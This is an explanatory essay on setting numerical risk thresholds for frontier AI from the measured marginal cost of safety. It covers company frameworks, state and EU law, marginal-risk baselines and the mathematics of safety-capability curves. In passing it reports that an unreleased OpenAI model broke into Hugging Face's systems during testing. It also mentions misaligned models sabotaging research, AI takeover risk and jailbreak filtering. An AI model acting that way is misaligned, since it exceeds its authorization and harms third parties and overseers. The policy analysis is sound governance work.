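# Setting AI risk thresholds from the measured marginal cost of safety

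## Risk thresholds and the marginal cost of safety

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer, a regulator or a society will accept from a technology. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades. For frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, people have not agreed on a limit or on how to find one. One possible way is to measure the marginal cost of safety, meaning how much useful capability a developer gives up for each further reduction in harm, and use it to help decide where to set the limit. The idea borrows from economics and safety engineering. It has no single founding text, and different people have argued for different parts of it.

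Every release carries some risk, so some risk threshold is unavoidable. A model that writes good software also helps, to some degree, people who write malware. Filters and monitoring reduce the harm, and stricter ones reduce it further but usually block some honest requests. The only sure way to eliminate the harm is to keep the model switched off, so whoever approves a release accepts some amount of harm, usually without writing it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, notes that risk tolerances are often implicit in company policies and practices, and that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

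Lawmakers and companies have begun to propose numerical thresholds for harm from AI. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been promoting in Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) adds that the danger to people would have to be imminent. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use the same two numbers to define a catastrophic risk. Why should the threshold be 50 rather than 5 or 500?

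### Risk and the kinds of threshold

Risk has two parts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines it as a composite of how likely an event is and how large its consequences are. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI risk over time, reduces this to one quantity, the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour. For misuse, where a person causes harm with a model's help, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate it as

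E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. Take some invented numbers. Fraudsters make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000, for an expected harm of $5 million a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 1.5% and changes nothing else, expected harm becomes $7.5 million, and the model has added $2.5 million.

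A risk threshold, or harm tolerance, limits this quantity or its two parts. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites this limit as a model threshold. By that standard, the draft bill's 50-person figure is incomplete because it sets how bad the outcome must be but, at least as the press described it, gives no probability. The choice of unit also matters. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide. An AI model that raised that total by 0.2% would add $1 billion a year, but might still fall outside SB 53, which counts property damage from a single incident.

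Regulators sometimes use several risk thresholds to divide risk into ascending tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines these tiers as categories of expected harm for which a developer sets the mitigations in advance.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stated safeguards become necessary. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" threshold for cyberattacks if, among other things, it can automate an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Developers use ability as a proxy for risk because they can test it before release, whereas harm appears afterwards and depends on other people. The proxy is imprecise because models with the same ability can carry quite different risks. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it often leaves out the surrounding threat landscape. It also leaves out how a model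 is released, so Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor. They set the factor at 1 for a model that anyone can query through a public interface. It is below 1 for a model limited to vetted customers and can exceed 1 when anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

Compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of calculation used in training, are even less directly related to harm. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. This threshold is easy to check, but it applies equally to harmless and dangerous models trained with the same amount of computation.

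Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, connect the first two kinds. A developer or regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable, then models how a given ability could lead to harm, and works out the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit under given safeguards. Capability tests can then guide day-to-day decisions. But somebody still has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and Anterola and colleagues judge that companies have so far set their thresholds ad hoc, with limited justification.

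### Three ways to find an acceptable level

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung set out three ways of arriving at the number.

One way to set a risk threshold is revealed preference, which infers what risks people will tolerate from those they already live with. Most people, for instance, accept the danger of driving in return for getting around. The inference is shaky where people do not know about a risk or cannot refuse it. Unlike the risk of driving, the risk that a stranger gets help designing a pathogen is not one that people choose to take.

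Another way to set a threshold is to copy one from an industry that has already settled on its limits. Besides the aviation figure, Ziosi and colleagues give the limits from British nuclear regulation, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Long practice supports these numbers, but their units do not carry over well to AI. A model that runs as thousands of simultaneous copies, some of them inside other companies' products, has no obvious counterpart to a flight-hour or a plant-year. The two nuclear limits also differ by a factor of a hundred, and British regulators too have to use judgement when a risk falls between them.

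The last is cost-benefit analysis, which means adding up the expected gains and losses under each candidate limit and choosing the limit with the best balance. It is the only one of the three that starts from the technology itself, but it is also the most demanding. Ziosi and colleagues consider it poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty because it does not account well for public goods or unquantifiable harms.

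A regulator still has to make value judgements whichever route it takes, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung name three trade-offs behind them. The first is between harms and benefits, such as whether a model that speeds up medical research should be allowed to do more damage than one that writes advertisements. Some company frameworks already lean towards allowing more harm where the benefits are greater. Meta's, for example, assesses benefits alongside risks.

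The second disagreement is over whether a risk limit should take the cost of mitigation into account. Some hold that the limit should protect the public, and that a developer who cannot afford to meet it should not release the model. Others hold that a limit set without knowing the cost will eventually forbid something valuable to achieve a reduction in harm that hardly anyone would notice.

Setting a limit also means deciding how much to tighten it when the estimates are poor. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI handles this with a safety margin, which must cover such things as tests that failed to bring out everything a model can do.

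### The proposal

The marginal-cost method tries to quantify the second of these trade-offs. It measures how much it costs to tighten the limit and uses the result to help decide where to set it. The marginal cost is the cost of the next step in tightening, rather than the total cost of safety.

Suppose a developer can adjust the strictness of a model's safeguards and has measured how many of 100 ordinary tasks the model still completes at each setting. In this example, whose numbers are again invented, reducing expected harm from $100 million a year to $50 million means the model completes one fewer task, while reducing it from $20 million to $10 million means it completes thirty fewer. The later step loses 150 times as many tasks per million dollars of harm avoided. A regulator with only the harm figures could not see that a limit of $100 million is very hard to defend, because half of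 that harm could be avoided at almost no loss to anyone. A limit of $10 million may still be right, but the regulator would have to argue that the last reduction in harm is worth the lost tasks.

Much of the method's appeal is that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that a developer should make a very cheap reduction in harm, and that someone should at least question a ruinously expensive one. Thresholds set without knowing what safety costs can be too lax or too strict, and no one would find out.

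Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* comes closest in AI safety writing to stating this idea. It describes a developer who will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and therefore picks the measures that add the most safety per unit of cost. Someone who wants more safety from this developer can invent techniques that provide more safety for the same sacrifice, or persuade the developer to sacrifice more. An earlier essay, *safety tax functions*, plots the safety investment that a technology needs as it grows more capable, with a separate contour for each fixed tolerance of risk. Both pieces start with a tolerance or budget and use costs to decide how to stay within it. Using costs to help choose the tolerance itself goes further and is more contentious.

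Redwood Research also considers a regulatory cap under which no company may create more than X% risk of an AI takeover per year. Such a cap would lead to efficient trade-offs, because each company would look for the cheapest way to comply. Redwood doubts that regulators will impose one. It expects companies to run takeover risks on the order of 10% or 20% a year, and argues that governments that believed this would do something far more drastic than negotiate the percentage. If a company did show compliance with an official limit, Redwood would doubt the risk assessment before it doubted the limit. This is a serious problem for any method that depends on measuring harm, and choosing a better threshold does not solve it.

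A more immediate objection is that even a well-measured cost of safety doesn't show how bad the harm is. If the schedule above, read as percentage cuts in harm, held for both a spam filter and a filter against help with biological weapons, the costs would be identical, but no reasonable regulator would set the same limit for both. A rule that simply relaxed the limit when safety became expensive would even set the loosest limits for the developers who had invested least in safety, because every reduction in harm is expensive when safety techniques are crude.

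In a closely related argument, *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) holds that the risk remaining after a developer has applied every available safeguard must still be limited and justified, and that the assessment must stay open to revision. Running out of safeguards does not make the remaining risk acceptable, and neither does running out of affordable ones.

Setting a threshold from the measured cost also requires a judgement of what avoiding a unit of harm is worth, because quantities such as fraud losses and refused requests have no common unit. Safety engineers have long used a similar rule, known as ALARP, under which an operator keeps reducing risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. In one special case, no separate judgement of worth is needed. Redwood Research suggests that one could define safety as the chance that a developer's own AI causes no catastrophe,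 and usefulness as the chance that nobody else causes one. Both are then probabilities of avoiding catastrophe, so if the catastrophes are equally bad, a percentage point of one is worth a percentage point of the other.

### Marginal cost and marginal risk

Marginal risk, a term used throughout company safety policies, is different from the marginal cost of safety. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, define marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a baseline, in contrast to absolute risk, which is the total. The baseline may be human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to make this kind of estimate. The analyst first estimates the risk of a scenario without language models, mostly from historical rates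 and past cases, and then estimates how much their use adds.

In the fraud example, the new model's marginal risk is the $2.5 million of harm it added compared with a world without it. Suppose a filter would remove $2 million of that harm but wrongly refuse one honest request in 200. The marginal cost of safety is the number of those refusals per million dollars of harm removed. Either quantity can be large while the other is small.

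The choice of baseline can make marginal risk look reassuring even when total risk is very high. The post *marginal risk is bs* criticizes the concept for excusing unacceptable risk-taking. A discussion of the post gives the example of three developers who each independently have an 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does is 99.2%. Without any one of them, it would still be 96%, so each can truthfully report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently specify whether their baseline includes the AI models already available. A baseline that includes those models rises with every release.

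Using marginal cost does not fully avoid this problem. Suppose a competitor releases an equally capable model with no filter, and the fraudsters switch to it. The first company's filter still refuses one honest request in 200, but it now prevents very little fraud overall, so its cost per dollar of harm avoided rises sharply. A regulator who counted harm this way would loosen the limit because the competitor had behaved badly. Williams and colleagues find a similar provision in several companies' frameworks, which allow weaker mitigations when a competitor's are weaker. They warn that total risk stays level only under conditions that may well fail, for example that harm does not grow with the number of people using poorly guarded models. Anyone who measures the cost of safety therefore has to set the baseline for harm first and hold it constant.

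Once the baseline is settled, with today's fixed thresholds as a point of comparison, the first step is to measure how capability varies with the amount of harm allowed. The next steps are to account for errors in that measurement and to turn the slope of the resulting curve into a limit. ALARP offers the longest practical experience with setting such a limit. The harder problems that follow are handling catastrophes too severe to learn from by repetition, dealing with companies that have reason to misstate their costs, and drafting a rule that regulators can revise as the measurements change.

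## How fixed thresholds are set today

The biggest AI developers publish rules for when a model needs stronger safeguards. Most of these rules are capability thresholds. The companies set the rules in advance, without measuring what the safeguards will cost.

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the main examples, and all of them keep changing. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July, as current. Google's version 3.1 dates from April 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

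### What triggers action

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom Anthropic suggests there are only hundreds. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The fourth covers models that can automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, currently in AI research.

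For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do, which is to make a "strong argument" for safety. At the lower weapons threshold, for example, a developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic does not say how large an increase would be significant.

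OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with two levels, High and Critical, in each area. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI needs safeguards during its development too, and must halt development until it has specified what they should be.

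OpenAI does define the severity of the harm it wants to prevent. Harm counts as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But OpenAI gives no probability, and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that this hardly says anything, since sufficiently minimizing the risk would be both necessary and enough at any level of capability. The objection seems right. Setting a risk threshold means deciding how much risk is sufficiently small, and OpenAI's wording leaves that decision to whoever reviews the release.

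Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels". Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each level as the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. It also sets earlier alert thresholds to give itself time to respond before a model reaches a level. The April 2026 version added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less extreme risks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model's potential for weapons misuse against both critical and tracked levels. Google deems a model acceptable if it reaches no level. If a model reaches one, Google has to judge whether its mitigations have reduced the remaining risk to "an acceptable level". It lists factors to consider but gives no figure, and says its assessments will often be partly subjective.

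Where these frameworks contain precise numbers, the numbers mostly measure ability. Anthropic counts its research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a model can produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. A company can at least try to check such figures against its own records, but they don't show outsiders how likely a catastrophe is once a model has crossed a threshold, or what probability of catastrophe the company would accept.

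A 2025 study by Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the same gap across the industry, with almost none of the twelve companies it covered defining a quantitative risk tolerance. The study graded each company's framework on 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, for how the company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs the process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. The grades predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks, but neither company has since added a numerical tolerance.

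Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must assess the overall risk that remains after mitigations. The main claims in the August *Risk Report* (2026) are made in words rather than numbers. For example, expected harm from known misalignment is "low", and severe misalignment that pervades a model undetected is "very unlikely". Such wording can be honest when there is little evidence, but it is hard to compare with a limit, and two readers who both accept "very unlikely" may have in mind probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred.

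### Where cost and benefit come in

The companies openly weigh costs and benefits. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why. Google wants mitigations to be proportionate to a model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". It can also accept weaker protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. OpenAI's internal safeguard reviewers try to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. OpenAI also holds that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability. If that is true, the marginal cost of safety is often low, and measuring that cost would be a good way to show this.

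Yet none of the three frameworks requires the company to measure how much a safeguard reduces usefulness, or to compare that loss with the harm the safeguard prevents. Anthropic comes closest. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, and could do the same at similar or lower cost, it commits to making a significant effort to match it. This treats a competitor's experience as evidence of the cost of safety. But the commitment applies only after a competitor has adopted the safeguard, and Anthropic does not promise to delay a release while it catches up.

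Companies sometimes publish the overhead of a safety measure. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computation used. The system examines a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning behaviour. OpenAI made it mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its most capable models after an unreleased model, during testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

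A marginal-cost calculation needs to know how much harm the monitoring prevents as well as the 20% it costs, and it needs both figures for laxer and stricter versions too. Checking one token in ten might cost far less and catch nearly as much, or it might miss short bursts of bad behaviour that matter most. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 20% is worth spending, and there is no better argument for 40% than for 5%.

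### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly told companies to write down their own thresholds and follow them. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model is dangerous. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion in these laws determine which risks a company has to address, but they set no maximum probability for a catastrophe. California's definition requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, and lawyers could dispute whether one chance in a thousand is material.

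The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a signatory to define measurable tiers of risk, justify them, and explain how it will decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The tiers must refer to what a model can do, and estimates of risk are optional. The company chooses what level of risk is acceptable, and if a model exceeds it, the company has to hold back the model or add safeguards. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has turned these requirements into a sample policy for a hypothetical developer, METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025).

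OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules, shows what this produces. It adopts the 50-fatality and $1 billion figures, so OpenAI now works with two definitions of severe harm, one set at 50 deaths and the other at thousands. OpenAI reports that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the published tiers describe abilities, and the upper two tiers for cyberattacks and for weapons closely follow the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework. The company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it does not publish what those levels are. The laws have therefore made companies explain their procedures without making them choose a tolerance that anyone else could check. (Whether companies or governments should choose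 it is a separate dispute.)

### When a competitor is less careful

All three companies let a competitor's behaviour affect how much protection they provide, but under different conditions. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in an area if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google treats competitors as one factor in deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, but it does not attach conditions like OpenAI's.

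Anthropic has changed its position most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the commitment to bring the absolute risk from its own models down to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. Anthropic now firmly commits to delay only in cases involving models that can automate AI research, and only if it has a clear lead or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are not yet as good. It can still choose to pause at other times.

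If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead when the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, its Risk Report must compare competitors' models and safeguards with its own, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. These rules require Anthropic to explain and consult, whereas OpenAI's conditions, at least on paper, limit how far its safeguards can fall.

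Anthropic bases its case for the change on a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. The world could end up more dangerous than if that developer had continued. Anthropic acknowledges that no such one-sided pause has happened yet. Google argues more narrowly that some mitigations benefit society much less unless every relevant developer adopts them. This is most plausible for misuse, since a criminal refused by one model can try another.

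The argument is weaker for misalignment, where a model causes harm nobody asked for. If a company's own model might sabotage its research, a competitor's equally untrustworthy model does not reduce that danger. Google's rules partly reflect this. They let the company consider other public models when it judges misuse, but leave them out of the corresponding judgement for models that can automate AI research. OpenAI's clause covers every area the company tracks, including self-improvement, so OpenAI itself has to recognise where the argument does not apply.

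The usual objection is that small increments add up. Suppose that each of twenty hypothetical releases raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 5% of its previous level. Every company can truthfully report that its own release made little difference, but together the releases make the chance more than two and a half times as high. OpenAI's requirement that a change must not meaningfully increase overall risk does not clearly prevent this, because it applies to one decision at a time. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer helps less than it appears to, because every company could settle for being slightly more protective than the worst one, then weaken its safeguards if the worst company did.

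The frameworks already contain a partial remedy, which is to measure a model's danger against a fixed baseline. OpenAI judges whether a model gives dangerous help to novices by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. For its higher weapons threshold, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model therefore cannot fall below the threshold merely because its competitors have improved. However, the companies allow a moving baseline when they decide whether to accept the danger. Anthropic partly addresses this inconsistency by promising to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small, which would at least let readers see the total risk grow.

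### Industries with numerical limits

Other industries have limits that leave less to interpretation. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours looks like the product of a precise calculation, but the European regulator's guidance for large aeroplanes gives a humbler history. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight-hours, of which about 10% came from failures in the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in ten million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them:

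1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The guidance calls the figure of a hundred an arbitrary assumption. But the starting point was a measured accident rate, and AI developers have no such rate for the catastrophes they worry about most.

Engineers can also check compliance with the aviation limit in a way that AI developers mostly can't. Instead of flying a new aircraft for a billion hours, they measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. If three hydraulic systems each fail once in a thousand hours, and fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Multiplying the failure rates of an AI model's refusals, a filter and a monitor can give far too low an estimate of how often all three fail, because an attacker looks for one trick that defeats them all, so their failures are not independent.

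Limits for rare disasters also vary enormously. Regulators of hazardous industrial sites often set a maximum yearly frequency F for accidents that kill N or more people. The Netherlands has long used a guideline of

F = 10⁻³ / N²

for accidents that kill ten or more. Hong Kong's upper limit is roughly F = 10⁻³ / N. For an accident that kills a thousand people, the Dutch formula allows one in a billion years and the Hong Kong formula one in a million. A thousandfold difference between two careful regulators, for broadly the same kind of site, comes from a single choice. By squaring the number of deaths, the Dutch treat one accident that kills a thousand people as much worse than a hundred accidents that kill ten each. Britain's limits, which belong with the ALARP approach, differ again.

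A developer who wanted to borrow a numerical limit for OpenAI's "thousands of people" would find several credible ones and no obvious way to choose between them. It would be very hard to show that an AI model met even the most lenient. Industries with numerical limits still have an advantage over AI, because a Dutch official and a plant manager who disagree about whether a site meets the limit both know what the limit is.

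### What a limit fixed in advance protects against

People deciding whether to release a model have usually spent a lot of money on it, and a competitor may be about to launch, so they will find it easy to believe reassuring evidence. A limit written a year earlier, by people who did not know which product it would delay, removes some of their discretion. It also means that whoever wants to launch must argue for breaking a published rule, instead of the safety team having to argue for a delay against a revenue forecast.

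OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives this some support, since a rule written more than a year earlier appears to have stopped, or helped to stop, very expensive work. In August the company concluded that Astra, its next model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, at which its framework calls for a halt. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra, including about two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that the model was Critical, the first the company had placed at that level, and described the safeguards it would need.

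The episode also shows that much of the rule was unfinished. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced the rewrite after concluding that one might already have reached it. The halt was to last until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. The company would therefore write the conditions for resuming while under pressure to resume, which is the kind of bargaining that a limit fixed in advance should prevent.

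The thresholds also change over time. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of its framework in the two years to April 2026. Many of the changes seem to reflect lessons from experience. Anthropic once completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the deadline to six months. It explained that short intervals led to rushed, lower-quality tests. That may well be correct, but a company that simply found the deadline inconvenient could have given the same explanation, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Anthropic seems aware of the temptation to relax its commitments, and has promised to try not to make its public safety goals less ambitious merely because it has failed to meet them.

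Fixed thresholds also become harder to apply as models approach them. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A sharp line is useful when it is clear which side a model is on. Near the line, much depends on the company's judgement of its own model, and that judgement may decide whether the model needs months of extra work or none. Google's tracked levels reduce this problem by adding a smaller step before the big one.

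Another weakness of a limit set without reference to cost is that nobody knows how much it will cost to keep. Anthropic's original commitment to pause cost little in 2023, when its models were far from the levels that would have triggered it. By 2026 the company believed that keeping such a commitment could mean falling behind less careful competitors, and it gave the commitment up. The current policy describes this cost in general terms but does not estimate how far behind a three-month pause, for example, would have left the company, or how much risk the pause would have removed. Without both estimates, an outsider cannot tell whether the cost of keeping the commitment had become excessive or merely noticeable.

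## Measuring how much capability each unit of allowed harm buys

Developers can test the same model with its safeguards at several levels of strictness, whereas nobody can pause a company several times to see what each pause would have cost. The test results give the safety-capability curve, which shows the most capability attainable at each level of allowed harm. The slope of this curve is the marginal cost of safety.

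### From test results to a curve

The developer starts by choosing a unit of harm, a unit of value and a baseline for each. Testers must be able to count the harm at every setting, so they usually count a stand-in, such as the share of attacks that succeed. The unit of value could be the percentage of useful requests the model completes, its score on a reasoning test, or the cost of running it. The natural baseline for value is the same model without the safeguard. *SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a way to train safer reasoning models, defines the "safety tax" as the drop in reasoning performance from the model before safety training. If performance holds steady or improves, the tax is zero. The baseline for harm has to stay fixed whatever competitors do.

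Using successful attacks as a stand-in for harm can distort the shape of the curve, because the slope per successful attack can differ greatly from the slope per unit of harm. Suppose a weapons project has ten independent steps, and an amateur needs a usable answer from the model at every one. If the model gives a usable answer 90% of the time, the amateur completes the project 35% of the time. At 60% per step, the amateur succeeds only 0.6% of the time. Cutting the success rate per step by a third therefore cuts the project's success rate by 98%. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a simplified model of this kind to suggest that filters could reduce the help available for long, complex projects by several orders of magnitude, though they present it as an illustration rather than an estimate.

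Next, the developer varies the strictness and, at each level, re-optimises everything else it can adjust. Sharma and colleagues used one filter for users' prompts and another for the model's answers, each with its own threshold. They searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, while keeping false alarms below set limits. On one collection of multi-turn conversations, the filters could add at most half a percentage point of false alarms. Fixing the cost and minimising the harm, as this search does, finds points on the same curve as fixing the harm and minimising the cost. Repeating the search with limits of 0.25 and 1 percentage points would give neighbouring points on the curve. A developer who tightened only one filter would probably overstate the cost of safety.

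The developer then discards any setting that another setting beats on both counts and calculates the slopes between the remaining settings. Here is an invented example.

| Harms allowed per million requests | Useful requests completed | Gain per extra harm allowed, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | – |
| 2 | 88% | 8 points |
| 5 | 94% | 2 points |
| 10 | 96% | 0.4 points |
| 20 | 97% | 0.1 points |

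If nearly all the million requests are useful, one percentage point is about 10,000 useful requests. Tightening the limit from 20 harms to 10 therefore loses about 1,000 useful requests per harm avoided, while tightening it from 2 to 1 loses 80,000. The average over the whole range is about 9,000, so it is a poor guide to either decision.

Suppose the developer had also tested a setting that allowed 6 harms and completed 90% of useful requests. The setting that allowed 5 harms and completed 94% is better in both respects, so the developer would drop the 6-harm setting. Keeping it would produce a negative slope, as if allowing more harm made the model less useful.

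No single row of the table beats a setting with 3 harms and 89%, but a mixture of two rows does. If two-thirds of users get the 2-harm setting and one-third get the 5-harm setting, the average is 3 harms and 90%. This works only if attackers can't choose their group. If they can keep opening accounts until they get the 5-harm setting, the mixture will allow more than 3 harms.

### The multiplier

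The same idea has a standard form in mathematics. Let s stand for a complete setting of the safeguards, v(s) for the value the model provides at that setting, and H(s) for the expected harm. The curve is then

V(h) = max v(s), subject to H(s) ≤ h

Instead of imposing the limit h directly, a regulator could charge the developer a price λ for each unit of harm. The developer would then choose the setting with the highest value of

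v(s) − λH(s)

If the developer subtracts 1 point per harm, the five settings in the table score 79, 86, 89, 86 and 77, so it chooses the one with 5 harms. If it subtracts 3 points per harm, they score 77, 82, 79, 66 and 37, so it moves to the one with 2 harms. For any given limit on harms, the Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price, is the deduction per harm that would lead the developer to the same setting without the limit.

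This price equals the slope of the curve. To see why, suppose that at price λ the best setting causes harm h\* and so provides value V(h\*). No other setting scores higher, so for any other level of harm h,

V(h) − λh ≤ V(h\*) − λh\*

Rearranging gives

V(h) ≤ V(h\*) + λ(h − h\*)

The right-hand side is a straight line of slope λ through the chosen point, and the curve never rises above it. If the curve is smooth at that point, the line is its tangent there, so λ = dV/dh.

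At a kink, many lines touch the curve without crossing it. The developer in the example chooses 5 harms at any price between 0.4 and 2, because tightening from there would lose 2 points per harm avoided and loosening would gain only 0.4 per harm added. A kink often marks the point where a developer has used up one way of reducing harm and has to turn to another that sacrifices more capability. Along a straight segment the price is constant, and a developer facing exactly that price has no reason to prefer one end to the other. At a price of 0.4, for example, the settings with 5 and 10 harms both score 92.

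The multiplier is zero when the limit does not bind. Suppose the model in the example causes 20 harms per million requests with every safeguard switched off. A limit of 30 would change nothing, and neither would raising it to 40, so the slope of the curve is zero beyond 20. A multiplier of zero means that the developer gains nothing from being allowed to cause more harm, but the harm is just as bad for its victims.

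Searching by varying λ can miss some settings. No value of λ selects the setting with 3 harms and 89%, because it lies below the straight line between its neighbours. But if the developer can't mix settings, that setting may be the best available under a limit of 3. This can happen with all-or-nothing safeguards, such as having a person review every answer. A developer using such safeguards should also search directly under each limit.

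### Finding the price for a language model

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate a multiplier, λ, for real but small language models. They train one scoring model to rate how helpful an answer is, r, and another to rate how harmful it is, c. They look for the most helpful behaviour whose expected harmfulness stays within a limit τ, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model's behaviour. The language model does not change. In the version where the mathematics applies exactly, the model writes several candidate answers, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc.

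This leaves only λ to find. In the researchers' mathematical model, raising λ never increases the expected harmfulness, so they can use a binary search. They estimate the expected harmfulness at the middle of a range of λ values, keep the upper half if the estimate exceeds τ or the lower half if it is below τ, and repeat until the range is very narrow. If the answers already meet the limit at λ = 0, they use that value. The calculation needs only a small set of prompts, with several sampled answers to each.

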